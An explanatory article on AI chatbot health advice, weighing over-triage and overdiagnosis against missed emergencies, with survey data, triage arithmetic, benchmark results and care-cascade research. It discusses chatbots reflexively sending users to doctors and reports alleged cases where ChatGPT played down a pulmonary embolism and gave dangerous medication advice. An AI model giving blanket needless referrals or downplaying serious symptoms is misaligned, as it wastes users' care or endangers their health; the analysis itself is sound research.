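# Chatbot health advice, overdiagnosis and unnecessary medical care

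## Overdiagnosis, triage and the use of chatbots for health advice

Chatbot health advice is the guidance that AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot give to members of the public who ask about symptoms, test results or treatments. An assistant here means a general-purpose chatbot or a health version of one. Its answers often end by suggesting that the user see a doctor. Referral advice is the part of an answer about whether, where and how soon to seek professional care.

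A chatbot's advice to seek care can get someone to hospital in time, but it can also send a healthy person to a clinic, where a test may find a condition that would never have caused any problems. Medical researchers called this overdiagnosis well before chatbots existed, and they have argued for years about how much harm it does. The dispute over whether cautious chatbots add to it is newer.

### Who asks, and why

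The most detailed surveys come from the United States. KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults there in late February and early March and found that 32% had turned to AI for health information or advice in the past year. Among these users, 65% said a major reason was wanting a quick answer, and 41% said a major reason was wanting to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other health professional. For 19%, a major reason was that they could not afford to see one, and for 18%, it was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Among users under 30, that last share was 38%.

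Sixteen percent of American adults had used AI in the past year for help in deciding whether to seek medical care. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 adults for the Pew Research Center in June and got 15% for a similar question. A quarter of adults said they had used a chatbot to work out what was causing symptoms. So roughly one adult in six or seven asks a chatbot for help with the decision that referral advice might change. The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) describes one of them, an assistant principal in Alabama who sometimes works 70-hour weeks. She asks ChatGPT and Copilot whether an ailment is worth time off for an appointment or can simply be watched, so the advice could prevent a visit as easily as cause one.

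In a May poll by KFF (2026), 29% of adults said they used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024.

Worldwide counts come from the companies, mainly OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026) reports that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about healthcare each day, and that more than 5% of all messages are on the subject. The weekly number of people was over 230 million that month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026), and had passed 300 million by July, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). These totals include people asking about insurance claims, exercise routines and what a doctor meant, as well as symptoms.

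Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* gives an outside estimate of the mix, based on a year of ChatGPT conversations shared by 73,852 people in the US. About one conversation in ten was mainly about health, the largest share of any of the 28 subjects. Counting emotional support as well raised the share to 22%. Questions about a symptom or condition made up a quarter of this broader group, or roughly one in eighteen of all conversations. People who volunteer their chat logs may not be typical, but even half that rate would mean a lot of questions about symptoms or conditions.

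OpenAI also reports that seven in ten health conversations happen outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. Those hours cover only nine hours of the day, so the figure is less striking than it looks. The Rutgers data give it some support, though, because health's share of conversations peaks around 5 and 6 in the morning, when few people are available to ask.

### Triage and its errors

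Triage is sorting people by how urgently they need care. Nurses do it when patients arrive at an emergency department, and chatbots do a version of it whenever someone describes a symptom and asks what to do. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), a test of AI models on this task, divides the possible advice into four kinds: ask for more information, look after yourself and monitor your symptoms, see a clinician non-urgently, or get urgent care.

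Chatbot answers don't always point to one clear level of care. When Hua and colleagues told ChatGPT that they felt dizzy and asked what to do, it first suggested sitting down and sipping water, then gave a long list of signs that call for an ambulance, and only at the end asked the questions that would have shown which advice applied. One reader might find this reassuring and another alarming.

Under-triage is advice to seek less care, or less urgent care, than a case needs. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) describes a possible example, a lawsuit in which a Florida man alleges that ChatGPT's advice discouraged him from getting treatment when he had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, and that he nearly died as a result. Over-triage is advice to seek more care, or more urgent care, than needed, such as sending someone to an emergency department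 with a complaint that could wait a week.

Two numbers measure how often these errors happen. Sensitivity is the share of people needing care whom the assistant refers. Specificity is the share of people *not* needing care whom it does not refer. Suppose that 1,000 people describe symptoms to an assistant, that 100 of them need a doctor, and that the assistant has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. With those invented figures, the outcome looks like this:

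| | Advice: see a doctor | Advice: stay at home | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs care | 90 (correct) | 10 (under-triage) | 100 |
| Does not need care | 270 (over-triage) | 630 (correct) | 900 |
| Total | 360 | 640 | 1,000 |

Three in four of the people the assistant sent to a doctor did not need one, although it caught 90% of those who did. People who did not need a doctor outnumbered those who did by nine to one, so even a modest error rate among them produced many unnecessary referrals.

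A more cautious assistant, with sensitivity raised to 95% and specificity lowered to 50%, would find five more of the people who need care but also refer 180 more who don't. Whether that is a good trade depends on the referral threshold, the probability of serious illness above which advising a visit does more good than harm.

The ratio of unnecessary to necessary referrals gets worse as serious illness becomes rarer among the people asking. If only 20 in the 1,000 needed care, the original assistant would refer 18 of them along with 294 people who did not need it. This matters for chatbots because their users skew young, and most serious disease is less common in the young. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 44% of adults under 30 use chatbots for health, against 17% of those aged 65 and over.

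### What overdiagnosis is

An over-triaged person has lost a morning and perhaps some money. Anything worse depends on what happens at the clinic.

A false positive is a test or judgement that signals disease in someone who does not have it, as when a mammogram shows a shadow but a biopsy shows normal tissue. Overdiagnosis is a *correct* diagnosis of a condition that would never have caused the person harm. For example, a blood test and biopsy might correctly identify a small, slow-growing prostate cancer in a man of 75 who dies of a heart attack at 82. Without the tests, he would never have known about the tumour. Finding it could not have helped him, and surgery for it might have left him incontinent. Further testing tends to clear up a false positive, but it only confirms an overdiagnosis, because the disease is really there.

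When doctors diagnose a tumour early, they cannot tell whether it will kill the patient or remain harmless, so they manage both kinds alike, as *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening*, a 2025 review, explains. The core of the problem, according to Hofmann (2017) in *On the Social Construction of Overdiagnosis*, is that nobody can observe overdiagnosis in an individual patient. Researchers have to estimate it from groups. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* says they often do this by comparing people who had early testing with people who did not. If the tested group ends up with more diagnoses and the untested group never catches up, the surplus is overdiagnosis. Similarly, a researcher who read every chat log and every medical record that followed still could not identify the patients whom a chatbot had started on the way to an overdiagnosis.

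Overtreatment and unnecessary care are broader terms than overdiagnosis. *How to conduct research on overdiagnosis*, a keynote paper from a 2016 meeting of European general-practice researchers, counts as overtreatment both the treatment of overdiagnosed conditions and the use of treatments that, on the best evidence, do nothing for the condition the patient really has, such as antibiotics for a cold. Unnecessary care, or low-value care, is the broadest term and covers any visit, test or treatment whose expected benefit does not exceed its expected harm. Bandovas, Leal and colleagues (2022), in *Broadening risk factor or disease definition as a driver for overdiagnosis*, define medical overuse in nearly the same way, as services whose potential harms exceed their potential benefits. Someone who sees a doctor for a cold and is told only to rest has had unnecessary care but has not been overdiagnosed.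 According to the keynote paper, overuse need not lead to overdiagnosis, but the risk of overdiagnosis rises in proportion to the amount of overuse.

Overdiagnosis happens in two ways. Doctors use more tests, and more sensitive ones, and find abnormalities that are real but harmless. Expert panels also broaden the definition of a disease, for example by lowering the blood-sugar level that counts as disease, so people previously considered healthy receive a diagnosis though nothing in their bodies has changed. Brodersen and colleagues presented these two types in a 2018 editorial. Other scholars replied in *Response to Brodersen et al’s ‘Overdiagnosis’* (2018) that they had described the same two types at a conference in 2014 and in print in 2016.

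Some writers use "overdiagnosis" more broadly. *Preventing overdiagnosis*, an influential 2012 article in *BMJ*, describes a broad sense that includes overtreatment, shifting diagnostic thresholds and disease mongering, which means widening the boundaries of illness to sell tests or treatments. The narrow sense is more useful for tracing the effects of chatbot advice, because a wasted visit, a false alarm and the diagnosis of a harmless cancer do different kinds of damage and require different evidence.

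The textbook cases of overdiagnosis come from screening, the testing of people who feel well. Someone who asks a chatbot about dizziness already has a symptom, so estimates from cancer screening do not carry over to them. But *Preventing overdiagnosis* also lists pathways that can begin with a symptom. Doctors may use very sensitive tests on people with a complaint, and a test for one thing may reveal another. For example, a scan for back pain may show a small lump on an adrenal gland, and someone then has to decide what to do about it. Doctors call such a discovery an incidental finding or, less formally, an incidentaloma.

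### From advice to treatment

Chatbot advice can lead to injury through a series of steps. The assistant advises seeing a doctor, the person goes, and the doctor orders a test, which may have little to do with the likely cause of the complaint. *Screening and overdiagnosis* (Bulliard and Chiolero, 2015) lists fear of missing a diagnosis, fear of litigation, financial incentives and the patient's need for reassurance among the causes of overdiagnosis. If the test finds something, it could be a false positive, an incidental finding or a real disease that would never have caused symptoms. Treatment and follow-up tests then come next. The series of events that follows the initial test or finding is called a care cascade.

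In Tanatarova's article, the dentist Andrew Elnazir says some patients now arrive already worried that they need a lot of work because of how a chatbot interpreted a photo of their teeth. A dark spot flagged as a possible cavity may only be a stain. This is one dentist's impression, and a dentist who recognises a stain can keep the worry from leading to unnecessary treatment.

Most chains like this end before treatment. If half of the 270 over-triaged people in the table go to a doctor, a third of those have a test, a fifth of the tests show something, and a third of the findings lead to treatment (these fractions are invented too), then 135 people see a doctor, 45 are tested, 9 have a finding and 3 are treated. Three needless treatments for every thousand people who asked is a small risk for any one user but a very large total across hundreds of millions. Small changes in the fractions change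 that total a lot. The assistant's effect also depends on how many of the 135 would have gone to the doctor anyway, since its advice made no difference to them.

The same links help the patient when the illness is real. OpenAI's January report describes a woman in San Francisco whose mother, in Indonesia, suddenly lost vision, which the family blamed on fatigue. ChatGPT's answer warned of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke. The mother checked her blood pressure, went to hospital and has since recovered 95% of the vision in the affected eye. OpenAI chose this success story itself, but it shows why many people would accept a lot of over-triage.

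There are four competing views of chatbot health advice. On one view, an assistant should send people to a doctor when in doubt, because it cannot examine them and a missed serious illness does far more harm than a wasted visit. Critics answer that needless referrals harm patients through care cascades and overdiagnosis, and take appointments away from sicker people. Others expect assistants to reduce unnecessary care, because a good one could reassure many people who would otherwise have gone to a clinic. Still others think the main danger is that companies could use assistants to sell tests and persuade healthy people that they are ill.

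## The case for sending people to a doctor when in doubt

People who want assistants to be cautious start from the difference in size between the two errors. A needless visit to a doctor usually costs a few hours, some money and perhaps a night of worry. A missed heart attack, stroke or blood clot can kill, and nobody can put that right the next day. An assistant should therefore advise a visit even when serious illness is unlikely, and the worse the possible illness, the smaller the chance that justifies going. (A later section turns this into a formula.)

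In the invented example above, the more cautious assistant found five more people who needed care and referred 180 more who did not. Those extra referrals seem more reasonable if one of the five has a clot in the lung. The 180 might well accept them too if asked beforehand, when they could not know which group they were in, just as people insure their houses even though most never have a fire.

The argument is stronger when the adviser can find out less, and a chatbot can't take a pulse, listen to a chest or press on a sore belly. A clot in the lung can feel like a pulled muscle or a panic attack, and a doctor tells them apart by examining the patient and ordering tests. Photographs are of limited help. Tanatarova reports that researchers at Northwestern Medicine tested ten apps that analyse photos for skin cancer, and none met the benchmarks for identifying worrying lesions. Users also leave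 out symptoms. This is one reason why chatbots that named the right condition in 95% of written scenarios struggled with real people in an Oxford University trial described by The Washington Times (2026).

Some people don't ask whether they should see a doctor. Naheed Ali, a physician in Miami, gave Tanatarova the example of someone who is tired all the time and asks which supplements help. He expects a chatbot to list iron, B12 and vitamin D, perhaps without mentioning thyroid problems, anaemia, sleep apnoea or depression. A chatbot that habitually suggested seeing a doctor would help this person.

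Some direct evidence of unsafe advice also comes from a test by Draelos and colleagues, cited in *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a paper on grading medical answers. Between 5% and 13% of answers to 222 patient questions were unsafe, depending on the model. Those models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old, and an unsafe answer isn't always a missed illness. But in an independent test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, the chatbot failed to direct users to care in more than half of emergency cases (Pye, 2026, *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*).

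### Who answers for a missed case

Scott Winters, the 55-year-old former pastor from Florida in the previous section's pulmonary embolism case, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 22 July 2026 (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*). He alleges that the model he used, GPT-4o, played down how serious his symptoms were (KYMA, *Florida man sues OpenAI after ChatGPT's guidance lands him in the hospital*, 2026).

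Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* adds that the advice was allegedly often mixed with spiritual guidance. Jezebel's *OpenAI Faces Its First Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Offering Near-Deadly Medical Advice* quotes one of the alleged messages: "God did not design your body to endlessly fail." Winters accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence and of putting engagement and profit ahead of public safety. OpenAI says it does not intend ChatGPT to replace medical professionals.

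Tanatarova also describes a wrongful-death suit that the family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy filed against OpenAI and Altman in October 2026. The woman died after tapering off her medication, and the family alleges that ChatGPT gave her dangerous and inaccurate advice. If so, the missing safeguard was probably a firm instruction to speak to her doctor before changing a dose.

Both accounts come from the plaintiffs, and two lawsuits among hundreds of millions of users are too few to show how often such things happen, but they illustrate which kind of error reaches a court. Someone sent for a needless scan by a chatbot would have a weak claim, because a doctor examined them and ordered the scan. If the scan led to an overdiagnosis, the patient would not know they had been harmed, since nobody can identify overdiagnosis in an individual. A sicker person who waited longer for an appointment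 because of unnecessary visits couldn't trace the delay to someone else's chat. So almost all the legal pressure on developers is to avoid recommending too little care. That pressure may grow, because a draft bill in Utah would set out who is legally responsible, including developers, when AI errors harm patients.

This explains why a company would choose caution, but it is not evidence that caution is good for patients. Supporters can fairly reply that the company and the patient have the same interest when the illness is real, since both want the embolism found. But their interests differ when the person is healthy, because the patient then bears the whole burden of the referral.

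### What the developers have written

OpenAI has reworded its rule on medical advice at least twice since early 2025. Its January 2025 policy barred users from performing or facilitating certain activities that could harm people's safety. These included giving tailored health advice that no qualified professional had reviewed, according to *API usage policy*, a developer's post on OpenAI's forum. The October 2025 version forbade "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice" unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved.

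ChatGPT kept answering health questions after OpenAI revised its usage policies, although Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* reports that many users thought it would stop. OpenAI said this was "not a new change to our terms", according to CTV News' *OpenAI updates policies so ChatGPT won't provide medical or legal advice*. The law firm Baker Donelson, in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, interpreted the revision as an attempt to limit liability while the tools kept working as before.

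The current version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, forbids "building or offering AI tools that provide others with tailored advice" that requires a licence, again without appropriate professional involvement. On its face, this wording covers a business that sells a chatbot doctor but no longer covers someone who asks ChatGPT about their own rash. OpenAI also requires human review before anyone automates a high-stakes medical action.

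Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has stricter written rules. Its *Usage Policy* has been in force since 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. The high-risk uses it lists include diagnosis, treatment recommendations and "interpreting an individual's symptoms or test results to triage". A qualified person must review any such recommendation before it reaches someone who might rely on it, and the recipient must be told that AI produced it. General information about how a condition or treatment works is exempt. Anthropic's 2025 *Usage policy update* had limited its high-risk requirements to output that consumers see.

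Read literally, the current rule is an odd fit for a person who asks Claude about chest pain at midnight, because no qualified reviewer is present. It makes more sense for companies that build health services on Claude.

Google uses disclaimers similarly. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* groups it with OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that shift liability for claims to users.

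OpenAI and Anthropic both tell people in their legal terms not to use their chatbots to diagnose medical conditions, The Washington Times reports. Yet OpenAI also invites health questions by offering a version of ChatGPT for health that can analyse medical records. In June 2026 it announced that its free default model now performed about as well as its best models on OpenAI's own health tests, according to Southern (2026) in *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*.

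Usage policies bind customers, but the advice a user reads depends more on how the company trains its models. OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants in its published Model Spec. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) told its models to give people medical information "without providing definitive advice that would be best given by a licensed professional", to add a short disclaimer and to recommend professional help "when appropriate".

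One example in that edition concerns a user who gets dizzy and can't see after standing up too quickly. The approved answer explains that this typically comes from a sudden drop in blood pressure, lists common causes such as dehydration and certain medications, and suggests standing up slowly. It advises seeing a doctor if the dizziness is sudden, frequent or severe, or if the user has another condition that could explain it. The answer that OpenAI marks as wrong just tells the user that they have orthostatic hypotension, the medical name for that drop in pressure. So the written default is to recommend a doctor under certain conditions, which is much milder than sending everyone to a clinic.

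On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including harm minimisation (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a target that its models do not yet fully meet. The spec's three goals are to empower users, prevent serious harm and maintain OpenAI's "license to operate". These goals reflect concern for both patients and the company, and an outsider can't tell how much each concern contributes to a particular referral.

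### What the models leave out

Results from NOHARM, a benchmark of medical advice, suggest that models do not already err heavily towards needless care, a tendency that would greatly weaken the argument for a cautious default. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist with a question about a patient. They picked 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and altered details so that nobody could recognise the patients.

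For these cases the researchers listed 4,249 actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or sending the patient to an emergency department. Three physicians scored each action from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more meant the doctor should take the action, so leaving it out was an error of omission. A score of 3 or less meant the doctor should not take it, so recommending it was an error of commission. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. An AI grader then compared each model's answer with the list, and it agreed with physicians about as closely as they agreed with one another.

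In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an immunotherapy infusion. Her next dose is due in two weeks and she wants to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose, involving her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist, and the grader found no errors in its answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with extra medication and a slower drip, which the researchers present as the weaker response.

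The 2025 version of the study covered 31 models. The worst gave advice that could cause severe harm in 22.2% of cases, and omissions made up 76.6% of errors. The latest version adds 1,000 variants of the cases and focuses on 20 notable models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The rate of potential severe harm now ranges from 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions account for more than 80% of severe errors. Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing, and it had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model.

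The scoring counted at least some unnecessary care as harmful. In a simplified example of an uncomplicated urinary infection, the harmful actions include needless advanced imaging and a trip to the emergency room. But nearly every model was better at avoiding wrong actions than at including all the right ones. Their typical fault was giving sensible but incomplete advice.

That finding doesn't carry over easily to people asking about their own symptoms. A doctor had already seen every NOHARM patient and decided that the problem needed a specialist's opinion, so there was usually something important for a model to leave out. Most people who type a symptom into ChatGPT may need no care at all, and for them the only referral mistake a model can make is sending them to a doctor. A model that behaves the same way in both settings could therefore make mostly omissions on NOHARM and mostly needless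 referrals among the public.

The scoring also overstates omissions in places. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the grader often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it, and that many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. The general-purpose models did better when prompted to be complete, so some omissions probably came from brevity. The physicians judged only medical harm to the patient, so a scan did not count as harmful for wasting money or taking another patient's slot. They rated many wasteful actions in the uncertain middle of the scale.

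The study also has an awkward result for the cautious view. It tested 101 generalist physicians in the United States on the same cases. They did better with access to GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but even then they scored below the leading models working alone. On this measure, an assistant that refers someone to a generalist is often sending them to a person who would write a less complete plan. The argument for referral has to rest on the other things a doctor does, which still matter a lot, such as examining the patient, ordering blood tests, prescribing and seeing the patient again.

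A different benchmark, *IatroBench* (2026), rates, from 0 to 4, the harm an answer could do by leaving things out. In one scenario about harm reduction (making a risky situation less dangerous), GPT-5.2 scored 4 while four of the other five models scored 1. The same model scored 0 on several scenarios in the "golden hour" group, named for the period when emergency treatment does most good. A model can do well on emergencies and still give too little help to someone who needs practical information as well as a referral to a doctor.

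### If the advice is always the same

If an assistant tells everyone to see a doctor, its users learn nothing about whether they need care. If 100 in 1,000 users need care, a user who gets this advice has a 10% chance of being one of them, the same as before they asked. The first assistant in the earlier table refers 360 people, 90 of whom need care. Its referral therefore raises a user's chance to 25%, and its advice to stay at home lowers it to about 1.6%.

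People who are always told to see a doctor may also start ignoring the advice. Suppose 100 people need care. The selective assistant refers 90 of them, and 60% of those go, so 54 get to a doctor. The other assistant refers all 100, but if its users have learned to skip the last line of every answer and only 40% go, 40 get to a doctor. In that case, referring everyone would miss more illness than referring selectively. Referring everyone gets more of these people to a doctor only if they follow the advice more than nine-tenths as often as the selective assistant's users do. These figures are invented, and the trials discussed later bear on whether real users behave this way.

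Defenders of caution can reasonably reply that "when in doubt" was never supposed to mean "always". Conditional advice like that in OpenAI's dizziness example is informative because the user can check whether the condition applies. An assistant can also mention a doctor to nearly everyone and still vary the urgency, from calling an ambulance now to raising the matter at the next check-up. A fixed rule works well enough when it covers only a few situations. The Washington Times reports that experts advise people with serious symptoms such as chest pain, shortness of breath or a severe headache to skip the chatbot altogether, and people are unlikely to hear that advice often enough to tire of it.

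The reply's weakness is that conditional advice leaves part of the triage to the user. "Severe" and "frequent" mean different things to different people, and a man with a clot in his lung who thinks he is just run down may decide that the advice doesn't apply to him. The answer that Hua and colleagues got about their dizziness had the same problem, because its useful questions came last. An assistant that asked them first would have fewer doubtful cases and refer fewer people, and those it did refer would have more reason to go.

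## The case that needless referrals do harm

Researchers who study overdiagnosis argue that a needless visit can do more harm than advocates of caution assume, because it can start a care cascade and delay care for someone sicker. They have gathered evidence on each step from visit to treatment, though mostly from patients whose visits had nothing to do with a chatbot.

### From the visit to a test

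A doctor can examine a healthy person and send them home, but this works well only if doctors have a fair idea of how likely disease is. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) found that many do not. In the study, 553 primary care practitioners in the United States, nine-tenths of them physicians, read written cases and estimated the chance of disease before any test, after a positive result and after a negative one. A panel of physicians set the correct ranges from published research.

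| Case | Before testing: evidence | Before testing: median estimate | After a positive test: evidence | After a positive test: median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42% | 80% | 46–65% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | 3–9% | 50% |
| Cardiac ischaemia | 1–4.4% | 10% | 2–11% | 70% |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–1% | 20% | 0–8.3% | 80% |

The case on ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, is close to what a worried chatbot user might describe. A 43-year-old woman has atypical chest pain, no risk factors, and a normal examination and electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity). If she then has a positive exercise stress test, her chance of ischaemia is still at most 11%, yet 78% of the practitioners would have treated her for it.

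The survey also included a pure arithmetic question about the chance that someone who tests positive has a disease. The disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and the test catches every case but wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people tested, one is a true positive and about 50 are false positives, so the chance is about 2%, but the median answer was 95%.

Most of the practitioners' error came from overestimating the probability of disease before the test. They adjusted their estimates about correctly for a urine culture and far too much for a positive stress test. The people an assistant over-refers mostly have a low chance of disease, and a doctor who assumes a higher chance will test and treat more of them.

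The survey used written scenarios, not real patients. Over half of the practitioners were still in residency training, many worked in academic centres, where patients tend to be sicker, and none had a reference tool. But *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* describes the same pattern among 414 family physicians in Istanbul, who overestimated the probability of a diagnosis in all six written cases.

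Doctors also order tests when they think disease is unlikely. In *Pretest expectations strongly influence interpretation of abnormal laboratory results and further management*, 87 primary care physicians recorded why they had ordered blood and other laboratory tests. They ordered tests to exclude disease in 62% of patients and for reassurance in 20%. They judged the chance of disease to be low in 43% of cases.

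Tests do little to reassure patients who are unlikely to be seriously ill. Rolfe and Burton reviewed 14 randomised trials with 3,828 such patients. Those who had a test were no less worried about illness, no less anxious and no less likely to still have symptoms months later than those who did not. About 1 in 20 avoided a repeat visit, according to TheNNT's *Diagnostic Testing in Low Pretest Probability Patients for Patient Reassurance*, an appraisal of the review. The Incidental Economist, a health-policy blog, cites an estimate that preventing one $100 visit this way costs between $4,000 and $16,000 in tests. It adds that teaching patients about their back pain prevents repeat visits about as well as testing does.

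Only three of the trials measured worry about illness, and their pooled result is compatible with a moderate benefit. TheNNT points out that many of the trials date from the 1980s and that most of the testing was endoscopy for indigestion, so a clear heart scan might reassure people better. The trials compared testing with not testing, so they do not show that the visit itself was useless. A doctor who listens and explains may reassure someone without ordering anything. But the evidence weakens one defence of needless referrals, that the tests at least give patients peace of mind.

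### From the test to a finding

In the study of 87 physicians, 64% of patients whose laboratory results came back had at least one abnormal value. They had ten tests each on average. Some abnormal values are expected even when nothing is wrong, because laboratories usually set the normal range to include only 95% of healthy people. If ten unrelated tests each flag 5% of healthy people, a healthy person has about a 40% chance of at least one abnormal result.

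Scans raise the same problem in a more troublesome form, because a shadow on an organ is harder to ignore than a slightly high blood value. O’Sullivan, Muntinga and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence and outcomes of incidental imaging findings*, combined 20 systematic reviews covering 240 studies and about 627,000 patients. They counted an abnormality as incidental if the patient had no symptoms, or had symptoms that the abnormality did not seem to explain. The share of patients with at least one such finding depended heavily on the scan:

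| Scan | Patients with an incidental finding | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CT of the chest | 45% | 36–55% |
| CT colonoscopy (findings outside the colon) | 38% | 21–57% |
| MRI of the heart | 34% | 22–46% |
| MRI of the spine | 22% | 19–26% |
| MRI of the brain | 22% | 14–31% |
| Whole-body PET or PET/CT | 2% | 1–4% |

The share of incidental findings that turned out to be cancer varied by organ, from 42% in the breast and 28% in both the ovary and the thyroid to 5% in the parotid gland (a salivary gland) and almost none in the brain or the adrenal glands. In one of the chest CT reviews, 917 findings needed further investigation and 19 were malignant, which is about 48 investigations for every cancer.

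The high figures for breast and thyroid may include both patients whose dangerous tumour was caught early by a scan for something else and patients with a harmless cancer that nobody would otherwise have found. O'Sullivan and colleagues raise the second possibility because doctors commonly overdiagnose both cancers. Their data cannot separate the two groups, and do not show whether the finding left patients better or worse off.

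The percentages in the table are also rough. Results differed widely between studies in 15 of the 20 meta-analyses, largely because radiologists disagree about which findings to report. *Potentially serious incidental findings on brain and body magnetic resonance imaging* gives a rate for brain MRI about ten times lower than 22%, mostly because it covers only findings that might be serious. Rates also depend on how thoroughly the scans are reviewed. When radiologists systematically reviewed scans of the first 1,000 volunteers in the UK Biobank research project, they found something potentially serious in 17.9% of them, while the radiographers operating the scanners had flagged 1.8%, according to *The UK Biobank imaging enhancement of 100,000 participants*.

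The 45% chance of a finding on a chest scan is higher than the chance of harm, because most findings are trivial and many lead to no further tests or treatment. How much harm the rest cause depends on what doctors do about them.

### From the finding to treatment

The clearest measurement of a care cascade comes from ECGs done before cataract surgery. The surgery is so low-risk that an ECG beforehand does not make it safer, yet many patients have one. *Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram* (Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues, 2019) used claims from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, to follow 110,183 patients with no known heart disease, of whom 12,408 had an ECG before surgery. The study compared heart tests, treatments, specialist visits, hospital stays and new heart diagnoses over the next 90 days between patients who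 had an ECG and those who did not.

About 16% of the ECG group had at least one such event, but many of them would have had one anyway. The ECG group had between 5 and 11 more events per 100 patients than the comparison group. The range is wide because some of the later heart tests may also have been routine preparation for surgery. Most of the extra events were tests. Per 100 patients, there were 1.4 additional first visits to a cardiologist and 1.2 additional new heart diagnoses, but only 0.33 additional treatments, or about one for every 300 ECGs. There was about one extra cardiac catheterisation, in which a doctor threads a tube into the heart, for every 670 ECGs.

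Spending rose much more than harm did. Ganguli and colleagues estimated that the ECGs cost Medicare $3.3 million a year and that follow-up care cost up to another $35 million. Cascades of follow-up care were more likely in older and sicker patients, in areas with more cardiologists, and when a heart specialist performed the ECG.

The ECGs weren't randomly assigned, so sicker patients may have been more likely to get one. The study adjusted for age and other conditions, but total Medicare spending was $1,707 higher per person in the ECG group, three times the gap for heart-related care alone. The cascades may have included care outside cardiology, or this group may have been going to use more care of every kind anyway.

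The type of test also matters. Patient Safety Solutions' *Medical Overuse Is Not Just An Economic Problem* (2021) describes a later study in which Ganguli's group looked at low-value tests at annual check-ups. The group found about 6 extra events per 100 patients after routine ECGs and 5 after urine tests, but none after a common thyroid blood test.

In *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey*, Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues (2019) asked 376 internists (specialists in adult medicine) about their experience of cascades, which claims data cannot show. Nearly all had seen cascades, 91% had seen one that uncovered something important and treatable, and 59% had seen one that uncovered a cancer. But 31% saw fruitless cascades at least monthly, while 15% saw useful ones that often. Cascades had harmed patients of 87% of the doctors. Most of these doctors meant distress,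 inconvenience or cost, while 16% reported physical harm. These are percentages of doctors, and the percentage of *patients* harmed must be far lower.

A third of the doctors said the test that started their latest cascade may not have been appropriate. They followed up because the finding seemed important (59%), because it was the local norm (44%) or because they feared a lawsuit (31%). A few had been sued for not following up an incidental finding. Doctors therefore face the same lopsided legal pressure as the companies that make chatbots, and a patient whom a chatbot refers as a precaution may see a doctor who orders a scan for the same reason.

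Official advice can also prolong a cascade. Scans done for other reasons sometimes show lumps on the adrenal glands. Almost none of these lumps are cancer, although O'Sullivan and colleagues found that about 12% come with a mild excess of the hormone cortisol. An American guideline from 2009 nevertheless recommended another scan after three to six months and then yearly scans for one or two years. European guidance from 2016 lets doctors stop scanning after a single CT without contrast if the lump is small and looks benign.

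### South Korea's thyroid cancers

South Korea shows how far the chain can run. In 1999 the government began a national cancer screening programme, which did not cover the thyroid, a gland in the neck. But clinics already owned ultrasound machines, and many offered a thyroid scan as an extra for $30 to $50. Women often had one while being screened for breast cancer, as *Role of breast cancer screening in the overdiagnosis of thyroid cancer* explains. (The commercial side of such offers belongs to a later section.)

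Ahn, Kim and Welch (2014) reported in *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"* that the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses had risen 15-fold since 1993 while the death rate stayed the same. Diagnoses rose from 6.3 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 63.4 in 2012, according to cancer registry figures in *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2021).

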